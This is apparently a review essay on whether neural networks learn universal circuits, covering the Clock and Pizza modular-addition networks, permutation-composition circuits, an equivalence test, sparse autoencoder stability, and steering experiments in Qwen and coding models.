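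The abstract algorithm also leaves out a difference that affects behaviour. Pizza networks are less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle, but a pure Clock network wouldn't be. Someone who knew only that both use approximate cosets couldn't predict which network would have this weakness.

### A disc or a torus

The same group went further in December 2025 with *On the geometry and topology of representations*, in which Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks don't differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described, because both form the same shape. The group is both questioning the earlier measurement and claiming that the networks are the same at the level of geometry.

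Their theorem is about the first layer of neurons after attention. It assumes that each neuron adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second:

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on the circle, and the phases φ and ψ determine where each wave peaks. The theorem describes all neurons with the same frequency as a group. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and plotting it for every pair of numbers gives a filled disc, the Pizza. If the phases are unequal, the group represents both points separately, and the plot is a torus (the surface of a doughnut) whose two angles give the two numbers. Adding the two points together flattens the torus into the disc.

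Under these assumptions a Clock is impossible, but that follows directly from assuming that neurons add their two waves when a Clock has to multiply them. The case against the Clock therefore depends on measurements of real neurons, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues provide three kinds:

- They downloaded the example Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined one group of neurons in each. In both, two directions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation, as expected for a disc.
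- They trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. (The main text gives 703 networks in total, and the appendix gives 703 of each design.) In both Clock and Pizza networks, the two numbers were usually close together, which implies nearly equal phases. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two designs were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart.
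- For 100 seeds of each design, with one to three layers, they used software that identifies a shape by counting its holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two separate loops and a hollow interior. The first layers of Clock and Pizza networks were mostly discs.

The appendix contains less favourable results. When the researchers applied Zhong and colleagues' measures, the networks overlapped but differed on average. For the measure based on small changes to the inputs, the distance was 0.77, which the researchers rate as a very strong difference. In the appendix they also describe both designs as "far from vector addition", although in the main text they call them nearly the same as a network that simply adds its two inputs. In networks with learned attention, a few neurons include a wave that depends on the sum of the two numbers, as a Clock requires. Clock and Pizza networks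 are clearly more alike than the 2023 paper suggested, but some of the difference it measured remains.

### What would count against a shared geometry

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two numbers' representations side by side instead of added together, and it formed a torus. Four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and its distance from the Clock and Pizza networks was 0.17 to 0.21. So the networks in the original dispute match each other, but not all networks that learn modular addition form the same shape.

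The researchers widen the claim to include this network, suggesting that networks learn either a universal shape, the torus, or a linear projection of it, such as the disc. They add that all the networks then carry out the same overall step from the torus to a circle of answers. This last part is not much of a discovery, because that step is modular addition written in terms of angles. Any network that starts with numbers on a circle and gets the right answers must carry it out.

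The claim about shapes could be wrong, however. It would fail for a network whose first layer formed a true Clock, because a projection can flatten a torus but can't multiply, so it can't put each pair of numbers at the angle of their sum. It would also fail for a network with no circular arrangement, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues filtered out are obvious candidates. An earlier study by McCracken and colleagues gives some reason to expect that these would fit after all. It found that waves describe neurons well across many training settings, and that narrow networks are more likely to mix frequencies, which could make an arrangement look less circular than it is. Fitting waves to the rejected networks would test this directly.

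Of the revision's new predictions, the disc in Clock networks was surprising. The torus was much less so, because a network that receives two circles side by side starts with a torus. On balance, the revision added some knowledge, but only about modular addition.

The paper's introduction says that its results "restore the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true". This claim is appropriately modest, because removing a counterexample to a hypothesis is not evidence for it. The discussion section makes the bolder claim that the work recovers the hypothesis, which results from a single arithmetic task can't establish.

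### Combining shuffles

Another group task that Chughtai and colleagues studied is to work out the combined result of two successive shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and unlike in addition, the order matters. The researchers concluded that networks do this with a general version of Nanda's algorithm. In this version, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In the network they studied most closely, two sets of matrices explained 85 percent of the variation in the output, and removing the other 15 percent didn't affect performance.

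The researchers called their evidence for universality mixed because the choice of matrices varied between networks. They accepted that the details differed but claimed that the networks were the same at a more abstract level.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues disputed the abstract part. They trained networks under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. One coset, for example, consists of all shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. A network that keeps track of enough facts like this can identify the overall shuffle without multiplying matrices.

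According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, a third paper, by Wu and colleagues, put the two accounts in one framework and showed that both were partly correct but had been impossible to compare because their methods differed. The mathematics makes this plausible. We can write a shuffle as a grid of zeros and ones, where a 1 means that a particular card moves to a particular place. Each cell therefore records whether the shuffle belongs to a certain coset. One of the two sets of matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' main network is a slightly reduced form of this grid, so tracking cosets and using these matrices are closely related.

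In this dispute, the networks were of the same kind but the analyses differed. Two teams that report different circuits in different networks might therefore have disagreed about a single network too. Until someone applies both analyses to both networks, it is reasonable to doubt the measurements.

McCracken and colleagues describe Stander's result as a refutation of Chughtai's and don't cite Wu's paper, which appeared the year before. They also use Stander's coset circuits to argue that their own algorithm extends from addition to shuffles. They haven't tested other groups and present the general claim as a conjecture. That is fair, because a group whose networks don't use cosets, even approximately, would disprove it.

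### A test for the same algorithm

Disputes about whether networks are the same at an abstract level would be easier to settle with a test that can give a negative answer. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They make variants of a network by altering only components that don't contribute to the task, so each variant should still use the original algorithm. They then check whether a variant's internal activity is more similar to that of its own original or that of a second network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time. The score is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the variant is always closer to its own original.

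To check the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other looked for duplicates averaged 0.01. Whether two sorting networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we care about. Researchers should decide this, like any matching rule, before they see the scores.

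Sun and Toneva also tested the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The scores agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were some unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium. The method also requires knowing which components belong to the circuit, so it can't replace finding the circuit in each model. But researchers who claim that two networks share an abstract algorithm could use a test like this to check whether they are wrong.

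### Different latents in the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a similar way. They argue that when latents fail to reappear with a new seed, the SAEs may still be finding the same region of the network's activity but dividing it up differently. Similarly, two maps can describe the same plane even if one locates a town by its distance north and east and the other by its distance north-east and south-east.

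They tested this idea on GPT-2 in two ways. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also closely approximated the unstable latents of other SAEs. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents by their direction. It worked about as well on SAEs it had not been trained on, with an accuracy score of about 0.7 out of 1, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent as unstable.

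The classifier is stronger evidence than the overlap between regions, because overlap alone wouldn't let a classifier pick out unstable latents in a new SAE. The unstable latents' region has an effective size of 59 to 65 percent of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. Two regions that each take up 60 percent of a layer must overlap, whatever the SAEs have learned.

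In the artificial data with features confined to a single plane, different SAEs found the plane but not the individual features, as this account predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

Even if the defence is right, it gives up the claim researchers usually want to make, that a particular latent stands for a particular feature. If only the region is reproducible, the individual latents in it depend partly on the seed, and interpreting them one at a time may be a mistake. To extend the defence to universality, researchers would also have to show that separately trained networks have matching regions, after correcting for the rotation between them.

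### Invalid tests and real differences

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, interprets failure with unusual care. One experiment used problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. Quirke found a direction in Qwen's activity that separated the problems with a plus from those with a minus, then added that direction to the activity to try to make Qwen perform the other operation.

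Quirke decided in advance to count a failure as a negative result only if the test passed two checks. The model had to solve enough of the problems without intervention, and the added direction had to change the output measurably without spoiling the answers to problems that already used the intended operation. Qwen passed these checks, and the intervention produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below 11 percent, well under the 30 percent that Quirke had set as a meaningful effect. In Llama, the test failed before Quirke could add a direction, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive rather than as a second negative.

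Quirke also notes that the valid failure rules out only a large effect for one direction at one place in Qwen. The operation could be stored elsewhere or spread over many components. Nobody has shown that the method would succeed at that place if the operation were there.

Another of Quirke's experiments is relevant to universality, although Quirke doesn't use it that way. Quirke trained a small network on addition and subtraction with three different seeds, to check that the method could transfer an operation when the network contained one. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the requested operation in a compact form that could be moved between problems. Quirke treats the other two results as inconclusive checks of the method. They may also reflect a real difference between seeds, and it would be worth finding out what those two networks do instead.

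*What, Where, and How* accepts a difference between models and narrows the claim of universality. It compares how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B process 58 programming elements in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each element, the study finds the neurons that are active in every example, then removes those that are also active when the keyword merely appears in a comment or quoted text. The share of neurons that remains measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the element.

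The models broadly agreed on which elements have the most specific circuitry, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The study concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they process it.

If this narrower claim is right, a third model whose circuitry peaks early, as DeepSeek's does, should also share more neurons between programming languages and have circuits that grow smoothly from layer to layer. Nobody has tested this yet, so it is too soon to say whether narrowing the claim was progress. With only two models, the differences could occur together by coincidence.

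The difference in layers may be partly a product of the measurement. In every layer of both models, the study counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. If outputs are generally larger in one model or in later layers, more neurons will pass there for reasons unrelated to code. In Qwen's late layers, nearly all neurons passed for some elements. In DeepSeek, almost none passed before layer 10 for the six Python elements that the study examines most closely, so any peak at layers 6 to 7 for these elements would rest on very few neurons. A threshold set relative to each layer's typical output would show whether the difference is real. The study confirmed some circuits by switching neurons off, but only for Python in Qwen, where four of seven elements clearly passed this test.

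### Whether matches get the same scrutiny

Checking failures more carefully than matches raises the reported recurrence rate even if every check is fair. Suppose half of 100 features have a counterpart in another network, and a test gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time in either direction. On average, the test will report 50 matches, which happens to be the correct number. If researchers then retest only the failures once and accept any new matches, the total will rise to 59. If they instead retest each failure up to four times, the total will rise to about 70, and about 20 of those features will have no counterpart. These figures assume that errors are independent across tests, but the direction of the bias doesn't depend on that. Retesting matches and failures equally often would remove the bias.

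In the modular addition dispute, researchers scrutinised results both for and against universality. Zhong and colleagues challenged the idea that all networks use the Clock, and later papers challenged both their finding that networks differ and the original description of the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues' general algorithm, which supported universality, also faced a rival explanation within a year or so.

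Quirke applies strict controls to apparent successes as well. In one experiment on adding and subtracting times of day, Quirke copied an attention head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21, but copying activity from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34. So the head was carrying something general about the context, not the instruction to add.

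Other papers repeat positive results without their qualifications. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as "a robust empirical regularity across modular-addition studies" and cites Zhong and colleagues among its sources. Zhong and colleagues found circles in many networks, but about two thirds of their one-layer networks failed the test of circularity they used. These networks may challenge universality in modular addition more seriously than the difference between Clock and Pizza does, but they have received much less attention.
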